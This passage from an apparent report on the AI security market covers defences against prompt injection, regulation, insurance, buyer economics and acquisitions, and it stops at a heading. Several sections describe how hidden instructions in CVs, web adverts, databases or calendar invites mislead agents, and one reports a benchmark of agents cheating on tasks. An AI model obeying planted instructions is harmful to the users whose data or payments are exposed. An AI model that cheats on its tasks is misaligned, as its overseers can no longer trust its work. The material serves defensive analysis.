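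CaMeL fails some tasks partly because its planning model has to write a program for data it will never see. Writing that program requires knowing in advance, for example, whether a calendar tool returns a date or a list of events. CaMeL also can't plan a task whose steps are in the untrusted text, such as "do everything on the to-do list at this web address". On an ordinary agent, such tasks are also the most dangerous. In the AutoDojo tests, standard attacks on GPT-4o mini without any defence succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and 63.9% and 43.3% in the two categories where the user was more specific. Some of the tasks CaMeL can't do are therefore ones that a company might not want to give an unprotected agent anyway.

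According to *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL is also much slower than a filter because it may have to write a program, rewrite it after errors and make extra calls to the reading model.

CaMeL appears to reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents 112 professional tasks in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* Running CaMeL on each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped develop CaMeL.

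Stronger models also leave CaMeL fewer attacks to prevent, at least in standard tests. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks might still work, as the stronger version of Shade did against Opus 5.

### Six design patterns

Some of CaMeL's developers joined Beurer-Kellner and others to describe six patterns for building agents, and CaMeL is an example of one of them. In all six, untrusted text that an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The team doubts that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees, and recommends building agents for narrower jobs.

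| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list, if the attacker is the user |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what those calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for the attacker's own document |
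| Dual model | One model plans, and another without tools reads outside text | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a full program before it reads outside text, as in CaMeL | Change values in the program, unless a policy blocks them |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, or plant text in the data the model retrieves |

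The third pattern would suit the recruiter. A separate copy of the model could read each CV and return only a score, so a hidden line in one CV could not make the system lower another candidate's score or email anyone. The hidden line could still get its author an interview, which was the attack in David C's example. Restricting a model's actions doesn't prevent harm that comes from its judgement.

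### Extensions and first deployments

Agents that operate a computer through the screen are hard to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before each step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes agents whose planning model writes programs with branches for what might appear. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without the restriction.

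Attackers couldn't add steps to these plans but could influence which branch the agent took. For example, an advertisement can imitate a pop-up that asks about cookies. The plan includes a step for closing such pop-ups, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and ends up on the attacker's website. CaMeL's policies don't help much here, because the same click action can close a window or delete a file.

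Teams of agents have another weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them, all running CaMeL. A user asked the team to summarise the job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. The database contained a hidden instruction to send an email to an outside address as well. The coordinator pasted the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user and sent the email. The coordinator made the same mistake as the web developer who pastes a surname into a database query.

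The fix is also similar. Multi-CaMeL, a system from Peters-Gill and colleagues, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

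Related methods have begun to reach commercial software. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers could use FIDES in its toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels follow the content from one tool to the next. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for GitHub's coding assistant and for MCP. In one scenario, a stranger posts a request on a public project for the assistant to publish information from a private one. A rule based on the labels can keep private content out of a public comment, however the request is worded. The release shows that a large vendor considers the method practical, but not how many customers use it or how well it works for them.

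### What these controls leave open

Guarantees like CaMeL's depend on someone writing the right policies. *SPA* (2026) notes that when each tool has its own detailed rules, those rules must be correct and complete for the system to be secure. For example, a company might let its assistant email any employee without approval. That would keep confidential data inside the company, but hidden text could still make the assistant email a coworker asking them to approve a fraudulent payment. A stricter policy would ask the assistant's owner for approval more often, and Willison worries that people who see too many requests will start to approve them all.

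Permissions also do little to prevent harmful text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who tricks a furniture shop's chatbot into insulting the company, then posts a screenshot. The customer needs no access to anyone else's data, so the shop can only restrict what the chatbot talks about. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon poses the same problem with far higher stakes. Restricting the model's tools doesn't make the answer less dangerous, so labs have to rely on training and filters.

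An ordinary security team can do much of the remaining work, including scanning model files, keeping the inventory, issuing short-lived credentials, setting up sandboxes and making the booking system check which patient a request concerns. It needs AI expertise to test a downloaded model for learned behaviour, to divide a task between a planning model and a reading model, and to judge whether the agent is still useful afterwards.

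Schulhoff says most of the prompt injection vulnerabilities they see come from poor conventional security practice, such as running untrusted code outside a sandbox, yet advises companies to find someone who understands AI deeply. These views are compatible because a conventional security team knows how to remove an agent's permissions, but may not realise that an agent allowed to read web pages is also taking instructions from the people who write them.

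## Why organisations buy, and what they can verify

The software company behind the recruiter's CV-scoring system could remove the model's unnecessary permissions, give each CV to a separate copy of the model, and conclude that it needs no special AI security product. It may buy one anyway because a law requires it to show what it has done about attacks on AI, or because an insurer or a customer asks. Whether the purchase makes anyone safer depends on what is required or asked for, and on whether the company can tell which products work.

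### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has one set of security rules for "high-risk" systems and another for the most capable models. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, so the developer of a CV-scoring system would normally have to follow the high-risk rules.

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. "Where appropriate", developers must also take measures against data poisoning, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to make a model err. A hidden line in a CV seems to be such an input, although the article doesn't use the term prompt injection. It also doesn't prescribe any particular test or product.

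One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its binding articles, also covers weaknesses in the ordinary computers and software around a model. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives "security controls" as an example of a suitable measure. A developer therefore has to consider attacks on the model, but can defend against at least some of them with permissions and isolation.

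These rules do not apply yet. They were due to cover systems like the CV scorer from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules.

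A shortage of standards was one reason for the delay. The law presumes that a developer who follows an official "harmonised" standard meets the requirements that standard covers. The Commission asked for such standards in May 2023, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. A company that wants to comply early therefore has no official measure of how much resistance to attack is enough. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in the law's security articles and offer their analysis to help people write standards and benchmarks.

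AI labs already have a more specific duty. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers must carry out and document adversarial testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could do harm across the EU. This duty has applied since August 2025, and fines became possible a year later. *Recital 114* (European Commission) allows the testing to be "internal or independent external", so a lab can use its own red team instead of hiring outside testers.

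### Voluntary standards

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, covers a much wider range of companies. It cites data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text comes from a third party, as reasons AI needs special attention. Most of its requirements would be familiar to a conventional security team, such as keeping an inventory and giving an AI system only the permissions it needs to function.

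ETSI requires ("shall") developers to test a system before they release it, and the organisation that deploys it to test it again. It only recommends ("should") that both use independent testers with relevant skills. A company can therefore meet the requirement without paying an outside red team.

The standard also comes close to accepting the vendors' premise that developers can't patch some weaknesses. It requires developers to tell the organisations that deploy their systems about any threats that the developers cannot resolve, and requires those organisations to tell their users. ETSI warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even with controls in place.

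In the US, NIST's guidance on AI security is mostly unfinished. Its taxonomy of attacks on AI has been final since March 2025, according to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), but it only classifies attacks and gives no advice on what to buy. The *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), which separates securing AI from using it for defence, is still a draft, and NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile is "not meant to replace existing frameworks" and is written for readers who already have a security programme. NIST also hopes to finish its control overlays, which adapt its existing catalogue of controls to AI, in 2027 if it has the resources, according to *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026).

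| Rule or guide | AI attacks it names | Role of conventional controls | Testing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Data and model poisoning, misleading inputs, attacks on confidentiality | Acceptable where they suit the risk | No particular test | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, most capable models | None by name | Required to protect the model and its infrastructure | Adversarial testing, by the lab or outsiders | In force |
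| ETSI baseline | Data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, model inversion and others | Make up most of the requirements | Before release and before deployment; independent testers recommended | Published, voluntary |
| NIST profile and overlays | Draw on NIST's taxonomy of attacks | The starting point | Not settled | Drafts |

These documents create demand because companies need to show an auditor or a customer that they have done something, but none of the documents requires a company to buy a filter.

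### How a rule can sell a product that doesn't work

In *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline*, Synack, which sells security testing, presents Article 15 as a reason to commission adversarial tests. It argues that policies describe what a company intends, while "testing produces evidence". This is sensible advice for many systems, but it goes further than Article 15, which leaves the choice of measures to the developer.

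A rule that requires a security product can create sales even for a useless one if the auditor checks only whether the company has it. If failing an audit would cost a company $50,000 and the auditor accepts any filter, a filter that blocks nothing is worth up to $50,000 to the company. A better filter is worth more only because of the attacks it stops, and a company that can't measure the difference has little reason to pay extra.

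The auditor could avoid this by asking about results, such as whether a patient's email can ever make the hospital's appointment agent disclose someone else's appointment, rather than whether the hospital has an AI firewall. The hospital could answer by showing that its booking system refuses such requests, and it would get no credit for a filter that let them through. ETSI's rule on permissions works roughly this way, since an auditor can look up what an agent may access without judging how well a model resists attack.

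### What insurers ask for

Insurers should care more than auditors about whether products work, because they pay for the losses. So far they have mostly asked about conventional security and record-keeping. *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Jeremiah Sahlberg of the consulting firm Tevora, who says insurers are asking about guidelines for using AI, inventories and procedures for evaluating risk. Tevora sells security and compliance services, so it benefits if clients believe insurers are becoming stricter.

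Some insurers also use outside scans of a company's suppliers when deciding whether to offer cover. *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Black Kite, which sells such scans, examined 18,160 AI suppliers and flagged a critical unpatched flaw at about one in three. Ferhat Dikbiyik, Black Kite's research chief, calls each flag "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole", because an outside scan can't prove that an attacker could use the flaw. He also says the AI supply chain is failing in ordinary rather than exotic ways. An insurer relying on these scans would reward a supplier for installing patches but not for training its model to resist prompt injection.

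Many insurance policies don't make clear whether they cover losses from AI. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, examines insurers' filings. Some insurers exclude AI losses, but most take no stated position, according to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings* (2026). RAND put insurers in the second group when it found no exclusion in their filings, so the size of that group is less certain. A customer whose policy doesn't mention AI may learn whether it covers a prompt injection only after making a claim.

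The insurer AXA XL describes four ways AI could cause a loss: payment fraud using a faked voice or video, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. Hinton's *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026) says each may involve different policies, and AXA XL doesn't say which would pay. Only the data breach is likely to involve an attack on the customer's own AI system, so "AI cover" could leave out the risk that an AI security product addresses.

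Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk, says insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) also reports her claim that standard security controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Whether that figure supports the vendors' third premise, that conventional tools fail to find or block attacks on AI, depends on what counts as an incident. If a chatbot invents a refund policy and a court makes the company honour it, neither access control nor a filter against prompt injection would have helped. A 2026 survey by IBM, which like DLTASKOP has something to sell, asked specifically about attacks on AI. It found that more than nine in ten of the affected organisations had lacked proper access controls, which suggests nearly the opposite of Kenneally's claim.

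Exclusions also make insurers less likely to sort good products from bad. An insurer has a reason to find out which defences prevent prompt injection only if it covers the resulting losses. It could then offer a discount to customers who use those defences.

### What customers ask of suppliers

A company's customers can demand security too. Under ETSI's standard, an organisation that uses an outside provider must investigate that provider and should make sure it follows the standard. The AI Standards Hub promotes the standard as a baseline that companies can cite in procurement and supplier requirements. If a hospital cites it, the software company that built the hospital's agent has to show that it meets the standard, and may ask the same of the lab whose model it rents.

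There is good reason to pass the questions on. In March, attackers released a compromised version of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to models, and that version was available for 40 minutes. Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers, installed it and later reported a breach. Mercor's customers hadn't chosen LiteLLM, and many may not have known that they depended on it.

How often contracts include such terms is unclear because companies rarely publish them. Meeting the demand could also become a formality. A supplier that receives 50 questionnaires has a strong incentive to buy a well-known product it can name in its answers, even if changing its own software would protect customers better.

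### Why good products may lose

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. His example was used cars, whose sellers know much more about their faults than buyers do.

The same can happen with filters. Suppose that a good filter saves a company $100,000 in losses and a poor one saves $20,000, and that vendors offer equal numbers of each. A buyer who can't tell which is which can expect to save

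0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $20,000 = $60,000,

and will pay no more than that. If a good filter costs $70,000 to supply, its vendor would lose at least $10,000 on every sale, so it leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only poor filters remain and will pay at most $20,000. Yet a sale of a good filter at $85,000 would have left both sides $15,000 better off, if the buyer had only known that it was good.

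If a share q of the filters are good, the most a buyer will pay is $20,000 + $80,000 × q. Good filters can stay on the market as long as this is at least $70,000, which requires q to be at least 62.5%. Buyers therefore need to be fairly confident, though not certain, that a filter is good.

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied Akerlof's argument to computer security in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). Customers can't easily see how secure a product is, so a vendor that spends more on security can't charge more for it. Anderson and Tyler Moore later pointed out, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), that vendors often don't know how secure their products are either. For example, a vendor that has tested its AI filter only on fixed sets of old attacks may sincerely believe that it stops 98% of them, and still be badly wrong about how well it would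 stop a determined attacker.

Buyers soon notice when a filter blocks honest users, because the users complain, but they may never notice a prompt injection that it missed. Vendors therefore have a stronger incentive to reduce false alarms than to catch more attacks, and a vendor that quietly chooses a lenient threshold may please its customers. To compare filters, a buyer can have several of them score its real traffic for a few weeks without blocking anything. That would give a good estimate of false alarms but little information about missed attacks, which the buyer has to test for separately.

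### The test that sells the filter

Vendors often offer to run that test themselves. Schulhoff says that most of the industry sells automated red teaming and filters, and that the red teaming helps sell the filters. In Schulhoff's example, a head of security worried about prompt injection contacts a vendor, whose test gets the company's models to produce hate speech or give customers bad advice. The vendor then offers a filter that it says will catch almost all attacks, and the company signs a large contract.

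The vendor in this story makes money both from finding problems and from selling the remedy. Its findings may be genuine, but it has a reason to present harmless failures as serious and to recommend its own product over cheaper fixes. For example, it would earn nothing if the hospital just fixed its booking system.

Schulhoff calls the account "somewhat speculative", and it isn't based on sales figures. Some people in the industry told Schulhoff they doubt that many of these products work well in practice. They also complained of misleading evaluations and of tests run only in English, although translation is a well-known way to disguise an attack. These opinions are anonymous, and Schulhoff chose which ones to quote. Schulhoff also sells training and red teaming, and so benefits if readers accept the argument.

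Buyer surveys don't settle whether vendors' tests drive sales of filters. HiddenLayer's survey found that most organisations had added an AI security budget, but that doesn't show why they added it. In Tevora's poll of security leaders, two in five said their company put AI innovation ahead of security, and only 16% said security came first. Tevora adds that security chiefs often get involved after the business has bought and installed its AI tools. That would make a filter attractive, because a company can add one without redesigning the product. A useful survey would ask buyers who ran the first test, what it found, and whether anyone attacked the system again after the filter was in place.

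Before signing, a buyer can ask the vendor to run its own attack tool against its own filter. Schulhoff predicts that the filter will fail. If so, the test would take the vendor very little effort, and a refusal would be informative. The buyer should choose the forbidden actions in advance and let the tool adapt to the filter. The buyer should also run the same attacks with the filter off and the agent's permissions reduced, to see whether reducing permissions, the cheaper change, prevents more of the forbidden actions.

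Schulhoff values some of what these companies sell, including monitoring and tools for compliance and governance, and sees some use for narrow filters, such as one that stops a chatbot from discussing competitors. The essay predicts a market correction once companies realise that general filters can't do what their vendors promise. Akerlof's model suggests a reason to doubt this prediction: buyers who can't observe missed attacks may take a long time to realise that the filters fall short.

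### What a benchmark can do

An independent benchmark could keep good filters on the market even if it makes mistakes. In the earlier example, half of all filters are good. If a benchmark passes 90% of those, how much it helps depends on how many poor filters also pass.

| Poor filters that pass | Good filters among those that pass | Most a buyer would pay for one that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | $80,000 |
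| 54% | 62.5% | $70,000 |
| 80% | 53% | About $62,000 |

A vendor of a good filter can cover its $70,000 cost with the first benchmark but not with the last, where the market fails again. A benchmark can move from the top row to the bottom one as vendors train their filters on its prompts or adjust their thresholds to suit it. New, secret prompts would slow this, and attackers who adapt to each filter would slow it further but make the test more expensive. Waibl and colleagues' comparison of 33 systems is independent of the vendors, which makes it much better than advertised figures, but it used fixed attacks.

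Buyers also have to check that a benchmark measures what they need. In early December 2026, Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often agents cheat on their tasks. Rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences that large help a company choose a model. But the tracker doesn't cover filters or measure resistance to attack, and an agent that never cheats might still obey instructions in a stranger's email.

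The tracker is also only partly independent. Gray Swan runs contests for AI labs, and Google DeepMind helped fund the one in October, though the funding evidently didn't get Google a good position in the ranking. Publishing the results helps, because outsiders can object to any that look wrong, which they can't do with a confidential report.

### Certificates and guarantees

A certificate saves buyers from interpreting test results, but someone has to decide what it certifies. The EU's only harmonised standard for AI so far covers how a company manages quality, and a well-managed company can still sell a filter that misses most new attacks. ETSI's companion specification for assessing whether a system meets the ETSI baseline was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Since the baseline is mainly about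 processes and controls, a certificate based on it would show that a company had tested its system but not whether the system did well.

A model's measured resistance to attack is hard to certify because it changes as attackers improve. Opus 5 withstood almost all of an older automated attacker's attempts at coding tasks, but a stronger version of the same attacker succeeded in 91%. A certificate based on the first test, though accurate, would have misled buyers about the stronger attacker. A useful certificate would have to name the model version, the attacker and the number of attempts, and expire fairly soon.

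Akerlof suggested another remedy: sellers can offer guarantees. Suppose a filter vendor charges $90,000 and promises to pay the buyer $120,000 if an independent tester defeats the filter within an agreed budget. A good filter costs $70,000 to supply and fails this test 10% of the time, so its vendor expects to pay out $12,000 and make a profit of $8,000. A poor filter costs only $10,000 to supply but fails 80% of the time, so its vendor expects to pay out $96,000 and lose $16,000. Only the good filter's vendor can profitably make this promise, so buyers can use it to identify the good filter.

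The numbers are invented, and the arrangement depends on a precise definition of defeat. Given how well adaptive attackers have done against filters, vendors would agree only to a modest budget. But the negotiation would at least produce a figure for how much effort an attacker needs, which advertisements leave out.

### Who pays the tester

Guarantees, benchmarks and certificates all need a tester that both sides can trust. When the party being tested chooses and pays the tester, lenient testers get more work. Anderson criticised European schemes for certifying conventional security products on these grounds in a 2001 paper, because vendors paid the laboratories and could look for the easiest one. AI security has similar arrangements, such as the test F5 commissioned of its own filter. Ownership can also create a conflict of interest, as when OpenAI, which sells models, agreed to buy Promptfoo,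 which tests them.

A large experiment suggests that changing who pays auditors can help. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally hired their own auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the payments. Pollution is also easier to recheck than a model's resistance to attack, since a second red team may fail where the first succeeded just because it had different ideas.

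In the research agenda by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked specifications for top-tier red teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Such specifications would let buyers compare offers from different red teams. However, the ranking involves a conflict of interest, because researchers at Irregular, which sells red teaming, helped design the interviews and workshop that produced it. Another contributor co-founded a startup that sells monitoring for agents, and the agenda's chapter on agents could help promote that product.

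RAND, whose researchers also worked on the agenda, handled conflicts of interest more carefully than most vendors do in their own reports. It chose reviewers with no financial interest in the recommendations, gave them the full disclosure before they began, and asked them whether the design of the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the conflicted parties. A review like this can catch conclusions that go beyond the evidence, but it can't show how experts might have answered questions written by someone else.

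Insurers, governments or groups of customers could pay for tests through a common fund, as in Gujarat. A single company can do something similar by hiring a tester that sells no filters and paying it a fixed fee whatever it finds. The company can then compare vendors' filters against the tester's attacks, and buy none of them if changing the agent's permissions stops the attacks just as well.

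## Startups, acquisitions and competition from AI labs

Companies looking for a tester that doesn't also sell filters or models have fewer choices than they did two years ago. Since August 2024, established security companies have bought more than 15 AI security startups, and AI labs have started buying them too. The purchases could mean that protecting AI takes a skill the established companies lacked, or that AI security is becoming a feature of conventional security products.

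### What 239 products protect

The AI Defense Matrix Catalog, a public list of products that defend AI systems, had 239 entries in 2026. It sorts them by eight kinds of asset, such as models and training data, and by the six functions of a security programme in NIST's general framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

Almost half the products are in one of the grid's 48 cells, which covers the protection of "runtime AI data", meaning prompts, retrieved documents and anything else a model reads while it runs. This cell includes filters. More than a quarter of the cells are empty. Only nine products help a company respond to an attack on its AI, and only two help it recover. The catalogue's maintainers searched for more and found mostly announcements, promised features and general recovery tools with an AI label. They say this is because technology can do much of the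 work of protecting and detecting, while responding and recovering depend more on people.

This is plausible for the hospital with the appointment agent. After a prompt injection, its staff would have to work out which emails misled the agent, whose appointments it disclosed and what to tell those patients. Logs would help, but no product could make these decisions for them. Still, because no product reliably prevents prompt injection, a market with almost no products for dealing with the aftermath serves its customers badly. The catalogue records what products claim to cover, not how well they work or sell.

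Incumbents quickly extended their products to the AI assets that resembled ones they already protected.

| AI asset | Closest conventional asset | Examples of companies that protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Code | Checkmarx, Snyk, Semgrep |
| Training data | Company data | BigID, Cyera |
| Computers that run AI | Cloud servers | Wiz, Tenable |
| Prompts, models, agents' tools and identities | None very close | Startups such as Lakera and Astrix, alongside Palo Alto Networks and Okta |

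Code scanners work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the code, and their vendors already have customers' permission to read it, so startups have little to add. But a code scanner doesn't help its vendor test whether a chatbot will obey a hidden instruction. That requires a stock of attacks, a reliable way to judge whether they worked, and people who know how models fail, which gave startups an opening. Incumbents soon entered this market too. Two startups have since been sold, Lakera to Check Point and Astrix to Cisco.

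Agents' identities fit this explanation less well, because managing accounts and permissions is long-established conventional work.

### Who bought whom

Few buyers disclose what they paid, so most published prices come from newspapers and analysts. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight acquisitions over 18 months. The prices it gives add up to about $2.6 billion, but more than half of that total is approximate. For example, it lists Protect AI at $650 million, while Software Strategies Blog (2026) gives an estimate of about $500 million.

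Channel Insider's *CrowdStrike Bets Big on AI Security With Pangea Buy* (2025) and Otto's *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (2026) attribute the prices of three CrowdStrike purchases to the *Wall Street Journal*. Three of the prices from early 2026 come from *2nd Most M&A Deals in a Quarter* by Momentum Cyber, which advises companies on such deals. Deutscher reported the price for Entro in *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M* (2026).

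| Announced | Buyer | Startup | What it sold | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Model testing | About $500 million (estimate) |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Model scanning and filters | $500 million to $650 million (sources differ) |
| 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Filters | About $300 million (estimate; officially undisclosed) |
| 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Filters | $180 million |
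| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Filters | $260 million (reported) |
| February 2026 | Palo Alto Networks | Koi | Monitoring of AI tools on employees' computers | $400 million or slightly more |
| February 2026 | Varonis | AllTrue.ai | AI governance | $126 million |
| Early 2026 | Check Point | Cyata | Agent discovery and control | Part of $150 million for three companies |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Automated red teaming | Undisclosed |
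| June 2026 | SailPoint | Entro | Agent security | $200 million (reported) |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler | Agent monitoring and filters | $400 million (reported) |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Automated red teaming | $95 million (reported) |
| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | Agent inventory and controls | About $700 million |

The startups acquired in 2024 and 2025 mostly tested models or filtered text, while most of those acquired in 2026 track what AI agents do or limit what those agents can access.

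F5 has now bought both kinds, starting with CalypsoAI's filters in 2025. When it announced the Zenity deal on 3 December 2026, its product chief, Kunal Anand, wrote that inspecting traffic is "necessary but no longer sufficient". Otto (2026), in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, quotes Anand's example of a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction. An agent reads the invitation and exposes files and passwords, taking only steps that its permissions allow. F5 sees the traffic but doesn't know what the agent is supposed to do.

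Zenity's product lists a company's agents, the tools each one can use and the data it handles. It could flag an agent that can change a database it only needs to read (Deutscher, 2026, *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*), which is ordinary access control. The product also checks each action against the customer's rules and can block the action or shut down the agent. It is harder to recognise a permitted action that doesn't serve the agent's purpose. Zenity relies partly on AI models to do this, and they can make mistakes, as filters do.

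F5 is paying a high price for Zenity, roughly 17 times a year's revenue. Zenity's last valuation was about $500 million. The revenue multiple assumes that the deal closes at the end of March, so the $20 million F5 expects Zenity to add to revenue in the current financial year would cover about six months. F5 cut its forecast of adjusted earnings per share by 4.1% because it will have to spend money on combining the products.

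CrowdStrike paid $95 million for Dreadnode, a price that is hard to explain by the quality of Dreadnode's attacks. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, they succeeded exactly as often as those of PyRIT and Promptfoo, which are both free. Dreadnode was faster, though, and the purchase also gives CrowdStrike the company's staff, its customers and a product that ranks the flaws it finds by severity.

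### New money and unreliable totals

Investors are still backing independent companies. The largest recent rounds include Alice's in August and HiddenLayer's $100 million, announced on 2 September 2026. Delta-v Capital led HiddenLayer's round, and Microsoft's venture fund took part. Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, puts the company's total funding at over $155 million.

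| Company | Raised | When | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer | $100 million | September 2026 | Model scanning, red teaming and agent protection |
| Straiker | $64 million | June 2026 | Agent discovery, testing and monitoring |
| AIR Security | $50 million | September 2026 | Firewall for agents |
| Rein Security | $25 million | October 2026 | Agent security |

The Straiker figure is from *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026). The last two figures are from *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) and *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026).

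Mark Hatfield of Ten Eleven Ventures, an investor in HiddenLayer, says in the company's announcement that its growth shows security teams "have concluded that AI needs its own category of protection" (HiddenLayer, 2026). HiddenLayer's annual recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, and it had signed over 50 new customers. The company didn't disclose its revenue, and growth from $1 million to $10 million would mean something very different from growth from $10 million to $100 million. Customers may also be buying to satisfy an auditor rather than because they think AI needs its own category of protection.

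How customers use AI security products is better evidence of what they think of them. CyberMaterial, a security newsletter, reports that vendors at the RSA Conference, a large industry event, said their customers mostly ran the products in monitoring mode and that none had successfully used them to block anything at scale. This would be consistent with customers having noticed the false alarms. Monitoring has some value, but it costs less to build than reliable blocking and is easier for an incumbent to copy.

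Estimates of total investment vary too much to be measuring the same thing. Mike Privette analysed three years of cybersecurity funding and counted both companies that protect AI and companies that use AI to defend ordinary systems as AI security. He found that they accounted for 9% of deals and 3% of the money. This implies that the average AI security round was about a third the size of other cybersecurity rounds, which fits a field of young companies.

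Software Strategies Blog (2025) counted $8.5 billion raised by 175 AI security startups in 2024 and 2025. If that were 3% of all cybersecurity funding, total funding for those two years would be over $280 billion. Momentum Cyber counted $563 million for the whole industry in February 2026, which would be less than $7 billion over a year. The blog must be counting many companies, or much larger rounds, that Privette left out.

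Counts of AI security acquisitions also include companies that mainly do something else. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Coker, 2026) describes Palo Alto Networks' September purchase of Console as an AI security acquisition, but Console uses AI to automate company operations and doesn't protect AI from attack. *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* (Curry, 2026) includes CrowdStrike's purchase of Seraphic for around $400 million, although Seraphic mainly protects web browsers. Momentum Cyber counted 144 funding rounds for AI security companies but only 10 acquisitions in 2025, then more than 10 acquisitions in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Most counts show that the pace of acquisitions has increased, though their totals differ.

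### Why market forecasts disagree

Forecasts of the market's size differ in how they define the market as well as in what they predict. Software Strategies Blog compared six and found that they cover different products and different years. Grand View Research includes hardware as well as software and services, and its forecast runs to 2033. Gartner's runs to 2030 and reaches $204.5 billion, but that figure covers conventional security products with AI built in, and Gartner states that the spending is not additional to what companies already spend on security.

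Suppose a bank pays $1 million a year for antivirus software, and the vendor adds an AI model that helps detect viruses. When the bank renews its contract, the $1 million counts toward Gartner's category, even though the bank is spending no more than before and its own AI systems are no safer.

Small differences in the assumed growth rate can also change a market forecast substantially, as can the choice of end year. A vendor can therefore choose the forecast that suits its presentation. A market worth S today that grows at an annual rate g will be worth S × (1 + g)^n after n years. A $10 billion market in 2026 would reach about $21 billion in 2030 at 20% a year and $29 billion at 30%. At 30%, it would reach about $63 billion by 2033.

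Bundling will make the market even harder to measure. If a firewall contract includes an AI filter at no extra charge, nobody outside the vendor can tell how much of the price is for AI security.

### Promptfoo's new owner

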